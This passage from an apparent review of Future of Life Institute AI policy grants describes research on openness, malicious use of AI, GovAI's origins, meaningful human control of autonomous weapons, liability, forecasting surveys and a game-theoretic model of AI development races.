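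He did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret, because sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good and outsiders might notice dangers that a developer's own staff overlooked. If very advanced AI was still far off, today's code would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so early openness might do little harm. Someone who cared mainly about people alive now might also prefer openness if it brought life-saving advances sooner. But a laboratory that planned to become secretive later could not credibly promise to share the benefits.

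Much of the argument depends on how a leading developer would use its lead. A wide gap would be valuable if the developer spent the extra months on safety, but if it spent them making its system still more powerful, the gap would protect nobody and the case against openness would be weaker. Bostrom showed that a lead would let a developer slow down, but not that the developer would do so.

It is unclear how much of this paper the FLI grant funded. The 2016 version acknowledges many people but lists no funder, and the journal added a funding note in 2019 that credits only the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's fund for basic research. Kumar counted the paper as SAIRC work because it covered subjects in the grant application. Bostrom had already written a bestselling book on superintelligence, so he would probably have written something similar without SAIRC. Chatham House,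 a London institute for international affairs, later cited the paper in a discussion of open-source AI.

### Planning for superintelligence without choosing a political side

The link to FLI is firmer for *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), which Bostrom wrote with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI. They released an early version in December 2016. The paper acknowledges grants from the ERC and FLI that supported part of the work. The FLI money was almost certainly SAIRC's, since Kumar had listed the paper as a SAIRC project two years before Dafoe won a grant of his own.

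They wanted to give policy advice to people who disagree about politics, such as socialists and libertarians, who want different things from the state. They asked how each person's views should change if that person expected machines that could replace almost all human labour, without trying to settle whose politics were right.

They called this a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow with a direction and a size to every point in a space. In the paper, the points are political positions, and the arrows show how the prospect of superintelligence should move them. Let *X* be the importance someone now gives to economic equality, and *Y* the special circumstances superintelligence would create. The aim is to find a function *f* that turns *X* into the importance this person should give to equality under *Y*. In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to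 everyone's *X*, so a libertarian would still care less about equality than a socialist, but both would care more than before.

This only works if there are patterns in what superintelligence means for different ideologies. Otherwise, *f* would be just a long list of separate answers. Bostrom and colleagues claimed to find some patterns, which they grouped under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

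Under efficiency, for example, they argued that avoiding disaster should matter more than usual, because superintelligence might bring a risk of human extinction that was not very small, and competition might lead developers to neglect safety. Most political views give strong reasons to avoid both outcomes, so people who disagree about taxes could still agree to spend more on safety research and on ways for countries to cooperate. The authors also suggested that scholars and philanthropists invest more in understanding global governance, including the possibility of a world government.

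They also considered paths that would give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if a catastrophe seemed close. These paths are harder to present as neutral because whether someone would welcome them depends heavily on who would hold the power. The method therefore works best where people's interests already align.

Bostrom and colleagues assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and left concrete policies to later research. In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong asked how complete they thought their list of desiderata was and why it was worth writing so early. The commentator guessed that Bostrom was starting a policy group under Dafoe.

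### The report on malicious use

SAIRC can most clearly claim credit for a report on nearer-term dangers. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Brundage and Avin chaired a workshop in Oxford on how "bad actors" might use AI. FHI's review for 2016 calls it a SAIRC workshop, and CFI helped to organise it. The 36 listed participants included specialists in computer security, drones and autonomous weapons, and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

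A year later, Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They acknowledged an FLI grant for part of the work but didn't specify which one. Two of the co-authors, Heather Roff and Jacob Steinhardt, held smaller FLI grants of their own, but SAIRC's grant is the most likely source. Brundage, the lead author, was SAIRC's policy fellow and had worked on the subject since he arrived, and the report came out of SAIRC's workshop.

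Brundage and colleagues looked only at technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new kinds of attack possible, and change the typical attack.

Fraudulent email is the clearest example of this reasoning. A criminal can send the same crude message to millions of people, or study one victim and write a convincing message, a technique called spear phishing. Spear phishing works better but takes time, so criminals have had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. If AI can research victims and write the messages, they can do both. More criminals could then carry out such attacks, and more people would become worth attacking.

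The authors applied similar reasoning to physical and political security. Attackers could use AI to control thousands of small drones that no human team could steer, or could make driverless cars crash. Governments could analyse data on whole populations and direct propaganda at particular groups. The authors thought the political dangers were greatest in authoritarian states, but they also worried that manipulated videos and targeted falsehoods could damage public debate in democracies.

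*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take misuse seriously when choosing what to study, and that the field borrow methods from computer security. These included red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The report also raised the possibility of assessing risks before publishing some research, and of building chips that would prevent someone from copying an AI model without deleting the original. It presented many of these ideas as questions for further study and acknowledged that its authors still disagreed with one another.

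The report excluded one topic Bostrom had proposed to examine, races in which competing developers neglect safety, and only briefly discussed another, machines that surpass people at everything. Its subject was still within his proposal, which had mentioned irresponsible governments and other "bad actors", but was one of the more practical parts.

Evidence of influence on policy is weaker. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and FHI sent written evidence. The committee later recommended that universities and research councils require AI researchers who apply for grants to show that they understand how others might misuse their work. In its case study, Oxford presents this as a result of FHI's research. But Oxford wrote the case study to demonstrate influence, and the order of events does not show that FHI changed the committee's decision. The case study also does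 not mention SAIRC.

### How GovAI began

GovAI grew out of another part of SAIRC's work. In 2016 Flynn and Dafoe set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group to study competition and cooperation between countries over AI. Dafoe was at Yale and was also an FHI research associate. By the end of the year the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

FHI's review for 2016 also said it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top US university. This was probably Dafoe, who joined Oxford's staff in September 2018. By then the group had become the Governance of AI Program. Kumar's page, which FLI updated in or after 2018, names Bostrom and Dafoe as its directors and describes it as the main research programme to have "evolved from this center". Oxford dates the Centre for the Governance of AI to 2018.

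SAIRC probably paid for some of the staff time spent setting up the group, since Kumar listed the group as a SAIRC project. Dafoe was already interested in the subject and might have pursued it at Yale without the grant. But Oxford gave him colleagues, volunteers and an institute willing to hire him, and the grant helped FHI provide them.

### Dafoe's grant of 2018

Work on Dafoe's $276,000 FLI grant could start on 1 September 2018, and Oxford employed him from 4 September. FHI had been planning the appointment long before then, so the grant supported the move but is unlikely to have caused it.

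Dafoe's team reasoned that governing advanced AI would require institutions that did not yet exist, and that hardly anyone was studying how to design them. The Future of Life Institute lists four workstreams in the team's proposal.

Part of the work concerned Chinese AI research and policy thinking. Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, told FLI that the aim was to understand China's ambitions in AI and its views on safety and cooperation. The grant supported research that GovAI had already begun. GovAI had published a report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, in March 2018, four months before FLI announced the grant.

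The team also proposed to study relations between governments and AI companies. Leung argued that private firms led the most advanced research and were the only prominent actors with stated ambitions to build artificial general intelligence. A treaty between governments would achieve little if it ignored these companies.

Another topic was verification, since states are more likely to keep an agreement if they can check that others are keeping it too. This is difficult for AI because algorithms are not physical objects and run on general-purpose computers, a problem that Brundage and colleagues had also noted when they compared AI with cryptography. The last workstream would examine which properties of AI systems might shape how states try to govern them. Leung described related research that modelled technological races and tracked where the world's AI talent and hardware were.

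Dafoe's team promised academic publications, workshops and consultations with leading actors in AI development and policy. FLI's grant lists do not link particular later papers to the award. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 OpenAI-led report, closely fits the verification topic because it covers ways for AI developers to make claims that others can check. Dafoe, Leung and Brundage were among its authors, but this does not show that FLI funded their work on it.

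Leung said at this stage that GovAI still did not have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", and that much of its work was about framing the issues. This was reasonable in such a new field, but Bostrom had promised in 2015 to develop policies that governments and companies could enact. By 2020 GovAI researchers had a more definite proposal, *The Windfall Clause*, under which AI companies would commit in advance to share extremely large profits. It built on an idea from Bostrom's book, published before SAIRC existed.

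### Who paid next, and where GovAI went

FHI had other funders throughout, including the ERC and the Leverhulme Trust, and by December 2017 Open Philanthropy was supporting its work on biosecurity, according to the Timelines Wiki. Open Philanthropy therefore did not simply take over when FLI's money ran out. It also made a grant to Oxford for "Research on the Global Politics of AI", the name Flynn and Dafoe had used for their group in 2016.

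The acknowledgements in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, illustrate the later mix of funders. They list this grant, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US research programme, but do not mention FLI.

SAIRC may have made GovAI easier to fund by giving it staff and publications to show, but it is less likely to have created Open Philanthropy's interest. According to Oxford's case study, Open Philanthropy's chief executive named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as one reason he came to take AI risk seriously. By about 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed nearly $115 million, across all recipients, to reducing risks from advanced AI, and an institute as prominent as FHI would probably have received some of it without SAIRC.

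GovAI was still part of FHI at the end of 2020. By November 2023 it was a separate organisation, and Chan, Stafford and colleagues (2023) listed it as an affiliation without mentioning Oxford. Ben Garfinkel, one of the GovAI researchers on that paper, had attended the 2017 workshop and co-written the report on malicious use. FHI closed in 2024, but GovAI's website still lists *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* and *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* among its research.

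Work also continued at Cambridge, where Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another author of the 2018 report, leads AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that CSER and CFI run together. According to the University of Cambridge, the programme works on neglected risks from AI, including malicious use. Chan and colleagues included researchers from both this programme and GovAI.

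## What did the autonomous-weapons grant pay for?

Heather Roff's grant of $136,918 paid for an attempt to define "meaningful human control" and for a database of more than 250 weapons that already had automated functions. Roff, a scholar of international relations, worked with Richard Moyes, who ran the British disarmament organisation Article 36. They presented their definition to diplomats at the United Nations in 2016. Diplomats still use the phrase, but governments have not agreed on what it requires. The grant did not cover the cost of FLI's own campaign against autonomous weapons.

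### A phrase without a definition

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. States began discussing such weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 2022).

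Moyes had coined the phrase the year before. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that campaigners and some states then took it up. Some campaigners wanted a ban because they doubted that anyone could keep meaningful control over an autonomous weapon. Governments that opposed a ban could also use the phrase, because nobody had settled its meaning.

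The vagueness was partly deliberate. After a 2024 conference in Vienna, Roff wrote in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes had privately called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. She and Moyes had begun working out its details in 2014, so FLI's grant expanded an existing collaboration. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, they promised a conceptual framework, a free dataset, publications and meetings, and Article 36 would take the results directly to diplomats.

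### What control would require

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not have real control.

They suggested four elements of human control:

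- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should behave as expected within known limits, fail without causing a catastrophe, and let its operators find out why it acted as it did.
- The user should have accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works, and the setting in which they will use it.
- A person should start the process while that information is still current, and there should be a way to intervene in time.
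- Identifiable people should answer for the result. They include the commander but also the organisations that produce the weapon.

Roff and Moyes conceded a lot in the element on timing. They wrote that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system could intervene when events moved too fast for a person. Having one machine stop another may be a good safeguard, but it is not obviously human control.

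Roff and Moyes applied the elements to three stages of a war, not just to a single attack. Before hostilities, designers, buyers and trainers have to build control into the weapon and the rules for using it. During hostilities, a commander has to weigh the weapon's expected effects against the risk of unwanted harm. Afterwards, there has to be a way to hold people responsible. For this stage, Roff had suggested comparing early autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers can be guilty of dereliction of duty if they fail to train or care for them properly.

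International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. From this, Roff and Moyes drew their strictest rule, that a person must make a legal judgement about every attack, at the tactical level. Under their rule, a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order and a fresh legal judgement. Otherwise, they feared, armed forces would stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever a machine did over a wide area and a long time, and the law would require fewer human decisions without any change in its wording.

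### The same missile in two attacks

One of the weapons in the study was the Brimstone, a missile carried by British Typhoon aircraft, according to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016). After launch, it can distinguish tanks from cars and buses and search for targets in an area its operators have chosen in advance.

Suppose a commander sends several Brimstones against a column of tanks on an empty desert road that a drone has watched for the past hour. She knows what she wants to hit, what the missiles will react to, and who else is nearby. An investigator would know whom to question if something went wrong. Intervention is the hardest element to satisfy because the crew may be unable to call the missiles back, so tight limits on the search area and flight time would have to make up for that. The attack still plausibly meets the standard,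 even though nobody steers the missiles to their targets.

Now suppose she orders the missiles to search a whole district, using day-old information. They work as they did over the desert, but she no longer knows whether the tanks they find will be abandoned, parked beside a hospital, or on her own side. She has less control because she knows less about what the missiles will find.

Moyes's companion paper for Article 36 (2016) described a similar case, in which a weapon attacks a group of fighting vehicles spread over an ever wider area. He argued that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operation always means less control, though a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. He could not say at what point a commander would know too little to make a reasonable legal judgement, and he acknowledged that the four elements did not immediately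 answer this. They also do not settle whether ten hits across a district count as one attack or ten. The elements are therefore useful for comparing two uses of a weapon, but a commander cannot yet use them to find the legal limit.

Control can also fail when a person fires the weapon. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, a report on Roff's database, raised the case of flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 by a Buk launcher. The person who fired may have mistaken it for a military transport, in which case they acted on inaccurate information.

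### The database of existing weapons

Roff built the database because the same few weapons kept coming up in debates. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, reported that delegates usually mentioned only two or three systems, such as Israel's Harpy, and that the ICRC had asked for more data. Roff used public sources to study weapons from the largest manufacturers in the five leading arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany.

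Roff coded each weapon on about 20 variables, mostly giving it a 1 if it had an ability and a 0 if it did not. Roff and Moyes (2017) combined the main variables into three indices in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of slides on the project.

| Index | Abilities that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | moving, navigating, homing in on a target, staying in operation |
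| Self-direction | identifying, distinguishing, ranking and acquiring targets |
| Self-determination | deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting or changing goals, learning |

Each index is a weighted sum of a weapon's codes, divided by the largest total a weapon could get, so the highest possible score is 1. A simple homing missile would get some points for self-mobility and probably none for self-determination. The scores depend on the choice of weights, and Roff and Moyes meant the scores to show trends and relative differences.

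The number of weapons varies between accounts. Kumar gave 284 in September 2016, the slides show 256, and Roff told Conn "about 250" in *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*. Roff may have removed some entries, or the slides may have an earlier count. The United States accounted for 31 per cent of the 256 and Russia for 27 per cent. The five countries' shares add up to 73 per cent, so the rest probably came from other countries or joint producers.

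Roff found that most "smart" weapons scored highly on self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, had abilities that counted towards self-determination. The trend was towards better target identification and communication, and towards systems that could learn and take on vaguer tasks. Rosenzweig (2016), in *AI on the Battlefield*, quoted a summary by the news site Defense One, which reported that the US military more often used AI to replace human operators than to help them, and compared the most advanced of these weapons to insects.

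The database helped counter the idea that autonomy is either present or absent, or that it belongs only to the future. But the variables in the slides describe what a machine can do, while in the briefing paper control depends largely on what the commander knows and where she uses the machine. A Brimstone would get the same scores over the desert road and over the district. The data therefore did less to show how people kept automated functions under control, which the project had also promised to do.

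Roff later called the dataset the first on automation in weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) was studying the same subject with money from the German, Dutch, Swedish and Swiss governments (SIPRI 2016). *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covered SIPRI's own dataset and appeared about a year after Roff's findings. FLI's grant probably made this kind of evidence available sooner, but others would have produced it anyway.

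### Where the phrase went in the UN talks

Roff and Moyes presented their work through much of 2016. The ICRC's record of a March meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), lists a talk by Roff on missiles and loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area while searching for a target) and one by Moyes on control over individual attacks. Both spoke to CCW delegates in April and at an event that Canada hosted in December.

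Roff also wrote a paper for the December meeting that compared "meaningful human control" with the US government's preferred phrase, "appropriate human judgment". She argued that the two were equivalent given what the law required. She also thought that weapons able to learn would be unacceptable, because commanders could not be confident of their effects. Article 36 presented the paper as a continuation of the FLI project, but Roff later credited Canada's defence department with supporting it, so it should not count as wholly funded by FLI.

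States moved the discussion into a formal group of governmental experts in 2016, and in 2019 they agreed on eleven Guiding Principles. Under one of these, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. This is weaker than Roff and Moyes's rule, since a government could accept responsibility for a weapon that made many attacks by itself.

The phrase was still popular at the Vienna conference in 2024, which drew participants from more than 140 countries. But *Fellowship Spotlight*, an interview with the researcher Anna-Katharina Ferl by CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes a shift towards talk of "responsible" military AI. Ferl thinks rivalry between the United States and China has made a binding treaty much less likely. She expects a mix of political declarations, regional initiatives and national policies instead.

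Talks were still going on in 2026. The CCW's expert group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members late in the year. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations for separate exchanges in Geneva in June on military AI more broadly, which the UN General Assembly had requested. By 2026 Moyes was also concerned with software that recommends targets to people. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, asked states to stop using such software to recommend targets until they had agreed on rules. The paper still referred to meaningful human judgement and control.

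The phrase was already in use before the grant, so its spread cannot be credited to the grant. Other funders were also paying for work on its meaning. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a paper on it months before FLI chose its winners, in a project that the MacArthur Foundation supported (CNAS 2015). The grant mainly added the four elements and the three stages. Roff said in 2024 that she had not seen much clarity result from the debate.

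### Objections and replies

Many critics thought "meaningful" was too vague for a legal rule. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states decided what kind of control they required. He has a point, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the Pentagon left "appropriate" undefined. Scharre (2017), a weapons policy specialist at CNAS, also told the UN that the exact word mattered less than what lay behind it. But Moyes's reply only justifies starting with an open phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) still called the phrase a placeholder, and thought the most important question it left open was which decisions to reserve for human operators.

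Ferl objects that governments can use the phrase to legitimise weapons as well as to restrict them. A state might claim that a weapon was under meaningful control because people had created the state's training, legal reviews and chain of command. Roff's later writing gives this worry some support. She insisted that human control meant processes and rules, not physical control, and gave the example of an autonomous aircraft that assesses threats, chooses a missile, fires it and flies home. She thought such an aircraft could be permissible, but not necessarily.

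Roff and Moyes's best defence against this misuse is the rule about individual attacks, which a state could not satisfy by pointing to a commander far from the fighting who had approved the whole operation. But the rule's strength depends on how "attack" is defined, which they left partly open. Moyes also proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate without the necessary human control, so that approval would depend on whether a weapon had that control rather than on what it was called.

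Roff also objected to people who took the phrase to mean that someone must pull the trigger for every shot. No army has ever had complete physical control over a weapon after release, whether an arrow or a bomb. Preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate automated weapon just because a person fires the mortar could kill more civilians. This is a good argument against that requirement, but it doesn't show that the automated weapon would be more accurate.

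In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), a robotics professor who had been a US Navy fighter pilot raised "meaningful human certification" as an alternative safeguard. Certification fits the first of Roff and Moyes's three stages, since testers can establish how a missile behaves before anyone uses it. But they cannot know who will be in the search area on the day of an attack, so certification would complement rather than replace the commander's judgement.

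### FLI's own campaign against autonomous weapons

Press reports on the database did not clearly distinguish FLI from its grantee. Defense One described Roff's study as a report from the "Elon Musk-funded Future of Life Institute", although Roff had written it at Arizona State University.

FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons itself. In July 2015, a few weeks after it announced the grants, it published an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. This letter was separate from the January one on beneficial AI. In 2017 FLI and Stuart Russell released "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt and kill people. In 2018 FLI organised a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

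The grants overlapped with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots more in people than in funding. Article 36 was a founding member of the campaign, and Peter Asaro, who held the FLI grant on liability, was one of its spokespeople. But none of FLI's three campaign projects was among the 47 awards in its two competitions, and Roff's budget was for research and meetings. Her briefing paper with Moyes did not call for a ban and treated the limits of acceptable autonomy as a political choice.

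Musk's signatures on the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge do not show that he paid for either. The letter probably cost little, since FLI then relied mostly on volunteers. FLI probably paid for the pledge from its 2018 budget for general work, which donors other than Musk helped to fund. The film's funding is harder to trace. General donors may have covered it, but Musk's money may have too, because at least $2 million of what he promised FLI did not go to the two competitions. FLI's grant announcements do not show who paid, so the campaign's costs belong in neither the narrow nor the broad count.

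## What came of the smaller grants on law, ethics, forecasting and AI races?

The ten smaller policy grants paid for papers, workshops, a book on codes of ethics and a mathematical model of races between AI developers. Two lines of work have the clearest record of later use. AI Impacts helped run a survey of AI researchers that other grantees relied on, and The Anh Han was still working on his race model in 2026. Peter Asaro had promised a book on liability for autonomous machines, but years after the grant ended his university still described him as writing one.

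### Who is liable when a machine causes harm?

Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, studied who should pay when a machine acting without supervision breaks the law or hurts someone, comparing existing legal rules with what such machines can do. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), he traced the problem to two features of these machines. He thought the law could handle the first if the second were absent.

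The first is unpredictability. In an ordinary product liability case, a court asks whether the manufacturer knew of the danger or should have foreseen it. If a system stops learning before it goes on sale, engineers can test it, but if it keeps learning afterwards, its behaviour depends on data its makers have never seen. A court would then struggle to say what they should have foreseen. The second is that a machine can cause harm, but the law cannot hold it responsible. Someone who uses a hammer as a weapon is liable for the injury, but an autonomous machine may have no such user.

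Asaro compared this with the law on employees. An employer pays if a driver hits a parked car on a delivery round, but the driver pays if the accident happens while the driver is using the truck to visit a friend. If a delivery robot left its route, there would be no driver to pay.

Asaro considered several remedies that courts already use. Under joint and several liability, victims can recover the full sum from whichever responsible party has the most money. He expected manufacturers to respond by stopping customers from modifying their products, and he noted that hobbyists and open-source programmers could rarely pay. Under strict liability, the owner or manufacturer pays even if it was careful, as the keeper of an escaped tiger would. Other researchers had suggested treating some advanced machines as wild animals and others as domesticated, but a machine that keeps learning might not stay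 domesticated. Insurance would require actuaries to estimate the risk, which is difficult when a machine's behavior is unpredictable.

Asaro feared that strict liability would keep useful products off the market. He wanted to rethink agency and responsibility instead, but conceded that it was "not yet clear how this might work". His own examples weaken the case for such a rethink. He thought strict liability might work for trading algorithms, self-driving cars and medical robots, where large companies could expect enough profit to accept the risk. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, noted that Volvo intended to take full responsibility for its self-driving cars. The gap in the law is wider for free software, and wider still for weapons. Asaro told FLI that people whom a system wrongly targets in war have no real legal recourse. Asaro (2017) also ruled out any autonomous use of force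 by police robots, since police must judge whether someone intends to do immediate harm.

He had promised a "book-length publication" with recommendations for policymakers. By September 2016, Kumar could list one paper, six workshops and three talks. FLI's figure of 87 workshops for the whole 2015 round, which Open Philanthropy repeated, included any that a grantee only attended. Asaro's six included two on blockchain, in Hong Kong and Sydney.

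Peter Asaro's staff profile at The New School describes the three-year FLI project as complete and says he is "currently writing a book" on advanced robotics and its social and ethical issues. That statement may be old, since the profile lists no publications after 2019, though it does list courses for 2027. The book may also not be the one he promised FLI. He later wrote a chapter on autonomous weapons for an Oxford University Press collection, according to The New School's *SMS Faculty Member Peter Asaro Publishes a Chapter*. It is closer to his earlier work on weapons than to the general theory of liability in his proposal.

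### Workshops on oversight and a code of ethics

Wendell Wallach's project aimed to connect engineers, lawyers and ethicists who were working on how to keep autonomous machines safe and controllable but often did not know about each other's research. The Hastings Center planned three workshops where they would agree on joint projects and outline a comprehensive plan. It also promised a special report, a journal issue and two public symposia, according to the Future of Life Institute. The centre released its final recommendations in 2018 as *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. The value of such a project lies mostly in the contacts people make, so it is hard to judge from publications.

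Paula Boddington and her Oxford colleagues wanted to lay the groundwork for a code of ethics for AI researchers. They planned to learn from medicine, where researchers expect to consider ethics whenever they plan a study, and to apply the lessons to medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading. They also planned to ask whether a code could anticipate the dangers of superintelligence research. The main result was Boddington's book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The team had promised "a solid basis" for a code, and the book, as its title suggests, is mostly about how to write a good one.

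The comparison with medicine has a weakness, because AI researchers in 2015 had no equivalent of a medical licence or an ethics committee. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, and an ethics committee can stop a trial before it starts. Even an excellent code for AI researchers would have depended on employers, journals or governments to enforce it.

### Forecasts and the paths to superintelligence

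Katja Grace's AI Impacts asked when machines would match people at most tasks, and what would happen then. Her proposal described two projects. One estimated how fast the brain and supercomputers can each pass signals through a network, to judge when computers would be powerful enough to run something as complex as a brain. The other collected examples of sudden jumps in past technologies, to see how likely one was in AI.

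Its best-known output, a survey on AI progress, was part of neither project. Grace (2015) reported in November that AI Impacts was interviewing AI researchers and that John Salvatier, a former Amazon engineer who had just joined, was helping to design the survey. FLI was then paying for a part-time researcher. Grace, Salvatier, Allan Dafoe and two others published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which appeared in a journal in 2018.

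Other grantees soon used the survey. Dafoe's 2018 proposal to the Future of Life Institute opened with a survey, almost certainly this one, in which the median AI researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Han's team cited it as evidence that experts disagree widely about how soon AI research will reach its goals, which is a premise of their race model. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. Such surveys record what AI researchers believe, and shifts between them are informative, but these researchers have no special training in forecasting.

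Seth Baum used fault trees, a method engineers apply to nuclear power stations. An analyst starts with the accident and works backwards to the events that would have to happen first, then estimates the chance of each. As an invented example, suppose that people could reach superintelligence by two independent routes, with chances of 10 and 20 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 28 per cent. If safety measures fail half the time, the chance of disaster is 14 per cent. A government rule that cut the failure rate to 30 per cent would reduce the chance of disaster to about 8 per cent. The tree shows where a policy acts and how much it helps.

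Baum and Anthony Barrett published a model of this kind in 2017, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. The method works well for power stations because engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so the model is better for organising an argument than for calculating a probability. The events may also not be independent. A race between companies could make both superintelligence and a failure of safety measures more likely, and multiplying separate estimates would miss this dependence.

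Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how to divide work between near and distant dangers. People are better at solving problems that are close at hand, which favours working on AI that resembles today's. Another reason to do this work first is that only people working now can prepare for human-level AI if it is ten years away, while many more researchers will have time to prepare if it is forty years away. On the other hand, general theory and training may be useful for longer. He proposed combining estimates of when AI would arrive with estimates of how quickly extra research loses value, and using them to recommend what funders should support. The answer would depend heavily on the forecasts, which is one reason AI Impacts' work mattered to the other grantees.

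### Jobs, taxes and financial markets

Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, asked how governments should tax and spend as machines replace workers. If every worker earns $100 and every unemployed person needs $30, a 7.5 per cent tax on earnings can support the unemployed when 20 per cent of people are out of work. When 60 per cent are out of work, the tax has to be 45 per cent, which gives the remaining workers less reason to make the effort that technological progress depends on. Webb wanted to find a path of taxes and subsidies that would avoid this problem. Only workers pay tax in this example, and the problem would be less severe if governments could also tax the income from the machines, which would be much larger by then.

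Moshe Vardi planned a one-day summit on AI and work in Washington in spring 2017, sponsored by the Computing Research Association. He chose Washington so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come, and he hoped for a calmer discussion than he saw in the press. The Future of Life Institute marks the 2015 programme as completed, but its programme page describes the winners' proposals and gives no results for Vardi, Webb or Cotton-Barratt.

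Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, studied financial markets, where programs already made many of the decisions and traded faster than any person could react. His team planned to build simulated markets, have trading programs adopt the strategies that earned most against each other, and then look for weaknesses that a program could exploit. They would also model how a sudden fall in prices spreads when banks owe each other money. The goal was to design market rules and monitoring that would keep markets stable.

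In *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017), Wellman and the finance professor Uday Rajan used trading programs as a case study for regulating autonomous systems in general. Asaro's question is easier to address in this setting because a trading program, though it also learns and acts without supervision, has an identifiable owner, and exchanges keep records of what it did.

### How Han's race model works

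Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, based his 2018 project on evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing best. His team first had to work out when competing developers would neglect safety.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which credits FLI's grant, sets out the basic model. In each round, two competing developers each either follow safety precautions or ignore them. The first to complete *W* rounds of work wins a prize *B*, which stands for dominance in some area of AI. The developers also share a market worth *b* per round, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

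Han and colleagues mostly used *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. If nobody detects unsafe work, each developer earns the following per round, excluding the prize.

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

For example, with *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the race is short and the prize is large. Two safe developers tie and split the prize, which adds 50 per round to each one's earnings. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds. It wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round, against a safe rival, and half the prize, worth 75, against another unsafe developer. Multiplying the unsafe developer's earnings by its chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − *p*, gives these average payoffs per round.

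| Chance of disaster (*p*) | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 61.0 | 30.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 0.6 |

At *p* = 0.6 the developers face a dilemma. Each earns more by being unsafe, whether the other is safe (61 against 51) or unsafe (30.8 against almost nothing). But both would earn more if both were safe (51 each) than if both were unsafe (30.8 each).

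### When unsafe development spreads

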